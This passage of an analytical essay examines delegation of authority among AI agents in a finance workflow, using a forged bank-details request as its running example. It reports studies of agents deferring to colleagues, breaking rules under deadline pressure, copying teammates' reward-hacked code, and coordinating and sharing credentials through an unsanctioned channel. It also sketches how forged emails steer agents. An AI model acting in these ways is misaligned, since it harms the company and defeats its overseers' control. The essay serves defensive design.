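Project Vend fits this view fairly well, since the changes that helped most were fixed steps and separate jobs, and a company can write both into an agent's terms. But exceptions go back to the finance manager, who may again face 300 a day. If most of them are early-payment discounts, she can write one rule to cover them and rarely see another, but if each one is new, somebody has to use judgement, and she may not have time.

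A company can use different arrangements for different tasks. Ferrazzi and Smith say that the same agent may be suited to working like a contractor on a routine process but need close supervision, like an intern, in an unfamiliar situation.

### The invoice under an AI manager

Suppose the finance manager appoints an AI manager over Intake, Supplier Records and Payments. The $4,200 payment doesn't need its approval, but Supplier Records refers the change of bank details to it as an exception. The AI manager reads the same email Intake read, sees that the supplier's name and the amount look normal, and approves the change. If it runs on the same model as Intake, it may well make the same mistake. The finance manager sees only the cases the AI manager passes up to her, so she never hears about this one.

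She could let the AI manager refuse or hold a change of bank details, but not approve it until somebody has phoned the supplier. The AI manager could make the call itself, as long as the phone system dialled the number already in the supplier's file and kept its own record of the call.

An AI manager is better suited to other decisions, where mistakes would do little harm. It could let Intake see the invoice's status for an hour, move an urgent invoice up the queue, or divide a fixed daily budget between two payment agents. After some months the finance manager might also let it approve small corrections to supplier records. She should exclude changes to phone numbers, because a fraudster who changed the number first would then answer the call meant for the supplier.

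## Whether a recommendation between agents stays a recommendation

All four positions let AI employees advise one another, and the strictest depends on it. Under a ban on granting permissions, Intake can't edit bank details, but it can recommend that Supplier Records edit them. If Supplier Records nearly always agrees, Intake controls the bank details in practice, and so does anyone who can fool Intake with an email.

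### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A manager who approves whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority.

In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A principal who succeeds picks the project they prefer. A principal who fails follows the subordinate's recommendation, because a blind choice could be very bad and the two parties' interests overlap enough to make the advice worth taking. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability:

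(1 − E) × e

Suppose the finance manager looks into one request in ten herself, and Intake has a definite view on nine in ten. Intake then decides 81% of the requests (0.9 × 0.9), even though she approves every one.

Following advice can be sensible. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates with more real authority show more initiative, though the principal loses some control. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common where agents work quickly. But a principal in their model has some idea of how closely the subordinate's interests match their own. Supplier Records may have no such idea about Intake, because a forged email can change what Intake recommends without changing anything else about it.

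### Why an agent obeys a colleague

The principal in the model follows advice because doing so is in its interest, but an AI agent may follow advice simply because its developers trained it to be helpful.

In management writing, a subordinate's "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking them over. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and say that an agent's zone covers every request that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break its standing instructions. They worry most about long delegation chains, in which each agent forwards a slightly wrong request because nothing about it looks forbidden. A request to change a supplier's bank details fits this description well, since honest suppliers often change banks.

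Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests why the zone may be wide. Developers train models to work as sub-agents, which carry out part of a task for another agent. A sub-agent that ignores instructions is usually less useful, so training tends to remove that habit. If a model meets other models mainly in this kind of training, it may come to treat every other agent as a colleague to go along with. This is a prediction based on how training works, not a measurement.

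*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government. It explains that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. When one agent's output becomes another agent's prompt, the receiver tends to treat the request as authorised. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore ask an agent that has it, and the second agent acts.

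This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy found in a compiler, except that the deputy now takes requests in ordinary language from colleagues who may have been fooled. Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent without permission creates a new agent that has it and delegates the task to it. This can happen only where the company lets agents launch others.

### Tests of deference

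How often agents defer to one another depends heavily on the model and the wording, but a single phrase can be enough to make an agent defer. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents working in sequence to choose between two treatment plans for a patient. One agent applied the clinical guidelines and correctly chose Plan A. Another, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended Plan B. An auditor then checked for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, and a summariser issued the final plan.

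In ten runs, the final plan was never B. In ten more, the researchers told the auditor and the summariser that the clinician was highly experienced, while noting that authorities may be wrong, and the final plan was B every time. The clinician made the same recommendation in all twenty runs, but the description of the clinician led the other agents to treat it as an order. Twenty runs of one scenario can't show how common this is, but companies give AI employees job titles, which are descriptions of the same kind. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations? (2026)* found in a related test that agents with lower status were more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

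Agents may also give way to colleagues of equal rank. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents at a time into discussions of a policy and gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose it. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of these objectors didn't oppose it in public. A weak signal from peers produced about as much conformity as an order from the top. The instructions encouraged this by telling the objectors that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to agree with the policy. Without those two statements, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, the test measured what agents said, and an agent that doesn't object in a discussion might still refuse to make a payment.

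De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the pull of a majority more exactly. They showed an agent which of two opinions every other agent in its group held, and asked it to choose one. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the chance of choosing the first opinion in almost every case:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

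Here m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 when everyone opposes it to 1 when everyone supports it. The model's own leaning is h, and β sets how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For example, a hypothetical agent with β = 2 and h = 0.3 chooses the first opinion 77% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 12% of the time when nine in ten of its colleagues hold the other opinion.

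A model's leaning can be strong enough to resist the majority. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, no matter how many agents started on the other side. But on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the same model could get stuck on the opinion it wouldn't otherwise have favoured. If several agents have each added "looks fine" to the supplier's request by the time Supplier Records reads it, a mild preference for caution may not be enough to outweigh them.

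Sometimes the pressure is to break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When a manager gave blanket permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. When an employee mentioned a deadline and the fine was small, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. The instructions in these tests mentioned the regulation without stating that it was compulsory, which partly excuses the models. When the instructions used the word "requires" and there was no such pressure, most models complied every time.

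In the same tests, Grok and DeepSeek complied far less when the regulation's wording changed from "expects" to "recommends", which is evidence that models can treat a recommendation as optional. This should not reassure a finance manager much, because the advice the models ignored was the safeguard. An agent might likewise skip a phone call that a policy only "recommends" because a colleague says the matter is "urgent".

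*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that agents disclose and authorise more than they should as they come to trust one another, though the same trust helps them finish their work.

### Copying a colleague's cheat

The largest set of experiments tested whether agents would copy a colleague's misconduct without being told to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each in writing beforehand.

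Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

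Seven percent of these agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody in the record had recommended cheating, so Vaid varied the labels to find out what the agents were responding to. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record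 without that sentence.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat the label as permission, which fits the difference it made and the reasons agents often wrote down for copying. The record may also show them how to cheat, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

When the cheating teammate also endorsed its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the endorsement. The endorsement added nothing to the effect of the teammate's example, whereas the system's label added a great deal. Intake's "I recommend accepting this" may therefore matter less than a company record that lists similar changes as "accepted".

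A warning from an honest agent brought cheating down to 20% when the record had no labels, but the same warning left it at 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. A company that wants agents to raise doubts should therefore make sure they can do so before any record shows the change as approved.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each invoice may prevent some bad habits from carrying over.

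Some models don't copy a cheat they can see was accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company shouldn't assume that a model that resists in one setting will also resist in the company's. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so a finance department would have to run a similar test with invoices.

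### When a score counts as the decision

A European privacy case has already involved an adviser that insisted someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score wanted to know the logic behind it and to have the data erased. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

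Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, with exceptions such as consent. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because the lender was free to ignore the score.

The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The National Law Review reports that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether a German exemption applied.

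In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU looked at real authority. The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to looking at formal authority when it held that a private company's cost estimates were only advice, because the FCC had to approve them. The American case was about whether an agency had given its power away, while the European case was about who owes duties to the person affected. A company could therefore be right that its agents only recommend, and a court could still treat a recommendation as a decision.

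Article 22 protects people, so it wouldn't normally apply to a corporate supplier's bank details. It could apply if one AI employee scored job applicants and another rejected everyone with a low score. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but a receiver that follows nearly every score would be hard to defend.

The rule may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the package would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a negotiating draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The proposed changes to the EU's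 AI Act are separate, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that they had to move faster because of deadlines in August. Even if Article 22 is loosened, the Court's main point might still hold, that something can be a decision even when it is called a score.

### Defaults that carry out advice

A recommendation can also take effect without persuading anyone. Suppose Intake's form has a field for a recommended action, and the workflow software applies that action after an hour unless Supplier Records objects. Intake's recommendation then works as a delayed order. It would remain advice if the software held the change until somebody approved it. The company may have chosen between these settings without much thought, or accepted the vendor's default.

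Motion's users approve automatic work once, when they set it up, so a recommendation that later triggers this work gets no separate review.

Handing over work in stages can hide the need for a decision. Huang and colleagues gave ambiguous travel and trading requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Working alone, the model asked what the user meant. In a pipeline where one agent interpreted the request and others carried it out, none of the agents with enough information to spot the ambiguity asked about it. Some requests for an unspecified trade became orders to buy. The researchers ran each condition only three times, but the cause is clear. The first agent's job was to produce a complete order, and nothing in that order showed that part of it was a guess.

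Agents can also fail to recognize advice as advice when it reaches them through a shared file. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist.

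The supplier file could mislead Payments in the same way. An email from a stranger becomes Intake's recommendation, and then an account number in an official record, where it looks to Payments like any other account number.

### Structured requests

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures. In a structured handoff, agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes on the request in free text without mentioning the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and ask.

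For the change of bank details, Intake's form might contain:

- Action requested: change a supplier's bank details
- Supplier's number, old account and new account
- Source of the new account number: email from outside the company
- Confirmed with the supplier by: nobody
- Intake's recommendation: accept

Ordinary software can check this form before any model reads it. It can reject a form with missing fields and hold any change of bank details that nobody has confirmed. The recommendation has its own field, so the software can't treat it as an instruction.

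But a complete form can still contain false information, and agents may find an official-looking form more persuasive than a paragraph. If agents treat "accepted" in a record as permission, they could treat "approved" in a field the same way, whoever filled it in. Only the system that makes or records a decision should therefore be able to write to that field. Vaid similarly suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

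### Treating messages as data

A company can also tell agents to treat messages from colleagues as material to examine rather than instructions to follow. This instruction alone is a weak safeguard, for the same reason that prompt injection works. When Vaid added a header stating that the team's record was for information only, cheating fell only from 86% to 80% in one model, GPT-4.1.

It is safer to keep the message away from the agent that holds the permission. Reid and colleagues describe a design to prevent leaks in which an agent writes a short program without handling the data itself. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going anywhere it shouldn't. An interpreter could similarly refuse to copy an account number from an outside email into the supplier file, however convincing the email was. But somebody has to read and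 judge some requests, such as a letter from the supplier saying that it has merged with another firm and both accounts are now valid.

When an agent does have to read the message, Supplier Records could assess the request before it sees Intake's recommendation. Reid and colleagues suggest something similar: hiding agents' answers from one another until each has given its own. This reduces conformity but not shared mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

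Asking an agent to double-check its answer also takes little effort. In the purchasing tests, Okamoto and colleagues did this with a neutral question after some answers. Agents that had followed the regulation stuck to their answer 80% to 100% of the time, while those that had broken it often corrected themselves. One model did the reverse, so a company would have to test its own model.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice, without prompting, when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then to challenge the sender or ask a person to verify it. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction." The threshold is difficult to set, because an agent that questions every routine correction would bring back approval fatigue.

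### Checking the original authority

The most reliable defence works even when the receiving agent isn't sceptical. Reid and colleagues say that a system should check each sensitive action against the authority that exists at that moment, much as a central server decides again at every step, rather than treat a message from another agent as proof of authorisation.

Agents sometimes rank their sources of authority correctly by themselves. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop? (2026)* tested agents that connected to a server and met a notice denying them access. Claude Code gave the server's policy more weight than its own prompt, which claimed that it had authorisation. There were only two trials per condition, so the result shows that an agent can do this but doesn't establish that it will. The check on authorisation belongs in software that the agent can't override.

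The software also has to check who is entitled to request this particular change, and whether they did. If it checks only whether Supplier Records may edit bank details, the fraud goes through. A permission written in ordinary language may not settle who can request the change or whether they have done so, because such instructions are ambiguous and depend on context, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization (2026)* observes. "Keep supplier records up to date" could cover the new account number or only a new postal address.

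The finance manager can remove the ambiguity with a rule that only the supplier can authorise a change to its bank details. Then, even if Intake strongly recommends a change and Supplier Records agrees, the old account number stays until the supplier confirms the new one.

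## Whether a ban on passing permissions can be enforced

If only the supplier can authorise a change to its bank details, the finance manager also has to know which agents can make the change. Under the strictest position, Supplier Records can't give its editing permission to anyone. But it could edit the file whenever a colleague asked, or send the colleague its password. Either way, the colleague could use the permission, and the manager's list of grants wouldn't change. Critics of a ban say it leads agents to delegate in these hidden ways. Its defenders think a company can prevent the worst of them.

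### The copy flag

The idea of separating the use of a permission from the right to pass it on is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access to a computer system as a table, now known as the access matrix. Each row stands for a program or user, each column for something that needs protection, and each cell lists what that row may do with that column. A permission can also carry a "copy flag", which lets its holder copy the permission into another row. With an asterisk for the flag, the three AI employees might have these permissions:

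| | Payment records | Supplier file | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | Read | None |
| Supplier Records | None | Read, edit | None |
| Payments | Read* | Read | Pay |

Payments can let Intake read the payment records, and can choose whether Intake's copy of that permission has its own flag. It can't let anyone else make payments. Lampson's reason for the flag was that, without it, a program couldn't stop a subordinate program that still had bugs from "wantonly giving away access". An AI employee that believes a forged email could also give away access.

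Removing every asterisk from the agents' rows does not completely ban them from passing permissions. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of a resource can give anyone any permission for it, and a program that creates a file becomes its owner. If Intake made a spreadsheet of suppliers' account numbers, it could share it with any agent. A company that wants a complete ban therefore has to make somebody else the owner of whatever its agents create.

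Lampson also saw that a program can't use the flag to stop its subordinate from cooperating with an outsider, for example to cheat on a test, because the outsider may pass in permissions of its own. His remedy was to require a special permission for adding anything to another program's row. The finance manager could use the same rule to control what Supplier Records may receive, as well as what Payments may give.

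### Predicting where a permission will end up

If agents can pass on some permissions, the manager will want to know whether Supplier Records could ever gain the right to pay. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general procedure can answer such questions.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. A command can check whether certain permissions are present, and then add or delete permissions or create or remove programs and files. A permission "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that didn't contain it. The starting arrangement is "safe" for a permission if no sequence of commands can make that permission leak. Some leaks are harmless. The finance manager, for example, is supposed to be able to grant the right to pay, so Harrison and colleagues suggest leaving trusted parties out of the matrix before checking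 whether it is safe.

The proof makes the commands imitate a Turing machine, a simplified computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each program in a line represents one cell of the tape and owns the next program. The symbol in a cell becomes a permission that the cell's program holds over itself. Another permission marks which cell the machine is reading and the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the right permissions, deletes them and adds new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program.

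If the machine reaches its final state, a command adds a permission that no program had before, which counts as a leak. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

For some systems, it is possible to tell whether a permission will leak. Miller and Shapiro make this point in *Paradigm Regained* to correct the common misreading that the result rules this out for every system. They say it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which the question has no general answer, but they also cite three protection systems for which researchers have shown that it has one. Harrison and colleagues similarly concluded that designers must consider restricted systems or individual cases.

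Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman identified some restricted systems in which a program can decide whether a permission can leak. If every command makes only one change, the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak has a limited length, so the program can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the proof, but the question remains decidable. Systems with this restriction are too simple for most purposes, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

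The question is also decidable if no command can create new agents or resources, because the matrix then has finitely many possible arrangements. But even ten agents, ten resources and three kinds of permission allow 2³⁰⁰ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Jones, Lipton and Snyder gave a more practical answer in the same year. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the general proof with their system, in which the time needed to find the answer grows only in proportion to the size of the system. In this "take-grant" model, a program with a take right over another program can take any permission the other holds, and a program with a grant right over another can give it any permission of its own. To check whether the right to pay could reach Supplier Records, software only has to look for suitable chains of take and grant rights.

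The drawback to this speed is that the model has no copy flag, so if Payments can give Supplier Records any of its permissions, it can give all of them. The manager couldn't let Payments share access to its payment records without also letting it share the right to make payments.

A complete ban makes the question simpler than either model does, because the manager can read the answer from the table. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the strict position, but the table shows only what each agent can do directly.

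### Acting for a colleague

Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read a file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can read it without ever getting permission. What Bob can do therefore depends on how Alice behaves as well as on who holds which permission. If nobody knows how she behaves, it is safest to assume that she will pass on anything she can. An analysis that assumes this can reliably rule out some outcomes, but it can only show that the others might happen.

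AI employees act for one another all the time, and a company that forbade this would lose the benefit of having several of them. But if Payments pays whatever Supplier Records asks it to without checking, Supplier Records can spend up to $5,000 at a time, even though the matrix still lists it as unable to pay.

Payments could also share its login, which is worse. Suppose Supplier Records wants to get the $4,200 invoice paid. It might do so with a narrowed token, with Payments' own credential or by asking Payments:

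| Route | What Supplier Records can cause | Whose name the bank records | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed token | One payment of $4,200 | Supplier Records | Cancel that token |
| Payments' credential | Anything Payments can do | Payments | Replace the credential, which also interrupts Payments |
| A request to Payments | Whatever Payments agrees to do | Payments | Make Payments refuse such requests |

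A strict ban removes the narrowed token, the only route that both limits the damage and records the right name. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues make this objection in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Like Jones and colleagues, they distinguish delegation from impersonation, but they add that the giver must be able to revoke delegated access separately.

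However, sharing credentials is the worse of the two hidden routes. When other agents send requests to Payments, it can refuse them, and only one agent holds a credential that the bank will accept. A ban would therefore achieve something if it turned every grant into a request, but it would leave the company worse off than before if it led agents to share credentials.

### The flag, the number or nothing

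Engineers argued over the same problem in the 1990s. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999, IETF RFC 2693) describes certificates that tie a permission directly to a cryptographic key, so whoever holds the matching private key can use the permission. The designers disagreed about whether to limit how far a holder could pass a permission on.

Some members wanted no limit on delegation. They argued that a restriction would fail, because anyone who could use a permission but not delegate it could lend out the private key or set up a service that signed requests for other people. They added that the restriction might encourage bad security habits.

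Others wanted a yes-or-no flag. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might let software manufacturers declare their own cryptographic products fit for export. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not want them to pass the permission to other companies.

Still others wanted a numerical limit on how many times in a row a permission could be passed on, to keep it from spreading too far. This was the original design, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. A person might need one more handover just to create a temporary key for a laptop. The number also didn't limit how many people could receive the permission at each handover, so a holder allowed only one more could still pass the permission to a thousand people.

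The group chose the flag, although Ellison et al. concede that the case for no limit has "logical appeal". They assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. The flag couldn't stop a person from signing requests for others, but they thought the lack of a network connection might.

Two of these assumptions look weak for AI employees. A language model may not be able to keep a key secret at all. Bucci and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever build an agent that can't be prompted into revealing its secrets. AI employees are also connected almost all the time, so one can easily sign for another. The assumption about hardware still holds, because a company can keep the key in a device or a separate service that the model can use but can't read. The flag is therefore much more useful if the agent never holds its own key.

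### Please do not delegate

Some still argue for no limit. Karp, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, criticises both the flag and the number in RFC 2693's tradition. In one example, a user who is allowed to query and update a database, but not to delegate either permission, wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. Because they can't give the program permission only to query, they might give it their own credential, which also lets it update the database in their name.

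Karp's other objection is that setting a limit requires knowing how someone else runs their business. A maximum of three handovers may suit every current process but fail when a supplier adds a step in which a second system signs each request.

Karp would replace the ban with a request, "Please do not delegate", or with a policy on who should receive what. Anyone who broke the policy would give a reason, and the company would log each exception and use the log to improve the policy. Karp expects most people to comply unless the policy keeps them from doing their jobs.

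That expectation is harder to defend for AI employees. In the purchasing tests by Okamoto and colleagues, some models treated a recommendation as optional. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, which Karp edits, says agents have been known to get around rules to finish a task. If so, a polite request is unlikely to restrain them. But Karp's database example is persuasive for any agent, because anyone who can't share a small part of their access may share all of it.

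### Agents that can talk

A company can also control the channel through which agents might pass permissions. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that designers can stop permissions from spreading even in a system where programs hand them to one another. In the systems the paper favours, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has access to both of them. A designer who doesn't trust Bob can avoid connecting Alice to him. Programs can't pass anything to Bob, even by cooperating, if no path leads from them to him.

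This argument supports isolation, but it also implies that a rule against passing permissions will do little if the agents can send one another whatever they like. AI employees usually have to communicate, because handing over work is part of their job.

Miller and colleagues' partial solution is to separate permissions from ordinary data. They examine an attack that W. E. Boebert described in 1984, in which a program with low security clearance writes one of its permissions into a shared file. A program with high clearance reads the file and uses the permission to copy secrets to the lower level. The attack depends on permissions being ordinary data. Most systems of this type keep permissions separate from data, so reading a file doesn't let a program obtain permissions from it.

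For AI employees, the equivalent is to keep tokens out of any text that a model can read or write. If Payments could see its token, it could paste the token into a chat with Supplier Records. If a gateway holds the token instead and adds it to approved requests to the bank, the two agents can discuss invoices without being able to share it. They can still ask each other to act, because a channel that carries information can also carry requests.

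### Shared logins and other leaks

Most companies are some way from this. In its August 2026 post, NIST says that people have quickly got into the habit of giving agents their personal and work credentials. It warns that sharing credentials, whether among people or agents, makes it unclear who is accountable. It adds that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that anyone who finds a bearer token can use it without proving who they are.

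A ban on passing permissions also would not stop agents from obtaining credentials that nobody meant to share. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. Some tools let an agent ask its user for more information, and an agent could use this to ask for a password.

Isolation can also fail. In a July 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's agents, some of them coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that one shared credentials with the others. A company shouldn't assume that two agents can't communicate just because nobody has connected them.

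Booth and colleagues asked in February whether agents' identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which bind a token to its holder's private key, as Niyikiza's design does. Supplier Records then couldn't use a copy of Payments' token without also having Payments' private key. This makes sharing tokens much harder, but it doesn't stop Payments from using its own token on another agent's behalf.

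In *Access control use cases*, an online forum discussion, one participant writes that some organisations, such as the US National Security Agency, do prevent people from sharing credentials. The methods add a lot of friction, but the participant thinks other companies more likely avoid them because people who can't delegate have to share credentials to get their work done. Where sharing isn't prevented, logs can help detect it. The participant agrees that a well-designed login audit could quickly spot unusual logins. This should be easier with AI employees, because a company knows which machines each one runs on and could raise an alert if Payments' credential was used on any other machine.

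One agent acting for another is harder to detect from a log, because the bank records Payments as the payer no matter who asked for the payment. In 1971 Lampson described an imaginary system with a useful safeguard. The system itself adds the sender's identity to every message, so the sender can't forge it. If a company's message system did this and attached the original request to each payment, the manager could see that Payments had made forty payments in a week at Supplier Records' request.

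### The rules each position needs

A company that adopts the strict position can reliably stop agents from creating permissions by denying them ownership rights, and can stop them from sharing credentials by making sure they never hold any. It can't stop one agent from acting for another, so each agent's system has to check the requests it receives. The company also needs a quick way to approve reasonable requests. NIST says the secure path must also be the easy path for consumers, and the same is true for AI employees. If Payments holds its own login and Intake needs to see one invoice's status, a ban could lead Payments to share the whole login when an hour's access to one record would have been enough.

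Letting agents pass on narrower permissions removes much of the reason to share logins. But Niyikiza's limit on the number of handovers has the same weaknesses as the limit that the RFC 2693 group dropped. A company may get better control from a relay program, as Miller and colleagues describe. In their example, Alice gives Bob access to the relay instead of to Carol. The relay forwards Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches it off, which also cuts off anyone Bob has shared it with. Payments could give Supplier Records a relay that forwards only this $4,200 payment to the bank. One agent would still be acting through another's access, but the company could see it and stop it.

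An authorization server receives requests for tokens, but it may not receive the requests that agents send one another. If it refuses to let Supplier Records make a payment, Supplier Records can still ask Payments to make it. The server's rules must therefore cover what Payments may do at another agent's request. They should also be simple enough to analyse. If agents can create helpers, and the permissions each agent may receive depend on what others already hold, the rules start to resemble those in the 1976 proof. The manager can avoid that problem for the most dangerous permissions by fixing a list of the agents that may ever hold them.

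An AI manager that can assign permissions is like an owner in Lampson's matrix. Harrison and colleagues' test leaves out trusted parties, but Seymour Cash's record of approvals gives a company little reason to treat an AI manager as such a party. A test that includes the AI manager would show that the right to pay could reach any agent allowed by the limits people set.

It is also not enough to let an AI manager assign payment rights but not use them. Ellison et al. saw no point in that restriction, because someone who can delegate a permission can create a second key and give it the permission. Similarly, an AI manager that could create agents could start a helper, give it payment rights and tell it to send $4,200 to the fraudster. The finance manager should therefore either stop any AI manager that assigns payment rights from creating agents, or let it assign those rights only to agents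 she has named.

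## Who answers when work passes between AI employees

Suppose the forged request gets past the company's rules, and Payments sends $4,200 to the fraudster. A month later the real supplier asks where its money is. The company probably still owes the supplier $4,200, and the finance manager has to find out what happened.

She needs to know which agent caused the payment, so that she can fix whatever failed, and which person authorised it, so that somebody can explain the decision. With a human clerk this is usually easy, because the bank's record names the clerk and the clerk can say who gave the instruction. When agents hand work to one another, both answers are harder to find. Payments made the transfer, but the invoice looked routine to it. The finance manager authorised Payments to pay invoices, but never decided to pay this account.

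### Finding the step that failed

The evidence is initially spread across separate systems. The mail system holds the email, the supplier file shows when the account number changed, and the bank has a record of the payment. None of these records refers to the others, so if Supplier Records made forty changes that day, an investigator has to match the records by time and amount. Intake's recommendation may be in a fourth system, or may be gone if the company deletes agents' conversations when a task ends.

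Even with complete records, every step may look reasonable, because each agent stuck to its role. The usual test of a cause is whether the loss would have happened without it. The fraud needed all three steps, so by this test all three agents caused the loss. But if Intake and a second agent had both recommended the change, and Supplier Records needed only one recommendation, the money would have gone to the fraudster even if one of them had not recommended it, so neither would count as a cause.

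It is more useful to ask which agent departed from its instructions and where a check would have stopped the loss with the least effort. Perhaps every agent followed its instructions, but nobody had told any of them to confirm new bank details. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that when people can't see how agents carry out delegated work, they can't easily tell incompetence from malice. The finance manager should give better instructions to an agent that misread an email, but she should cut off one that an attacker controls.

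Running the case again may not settle the matter, because a language model can respond differently to the same email and the company may have changed models since. If she asks Supplier Records why it made the change, it will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to it. She needs a record of what the agent received and did at the time.

### Finding the person behind it

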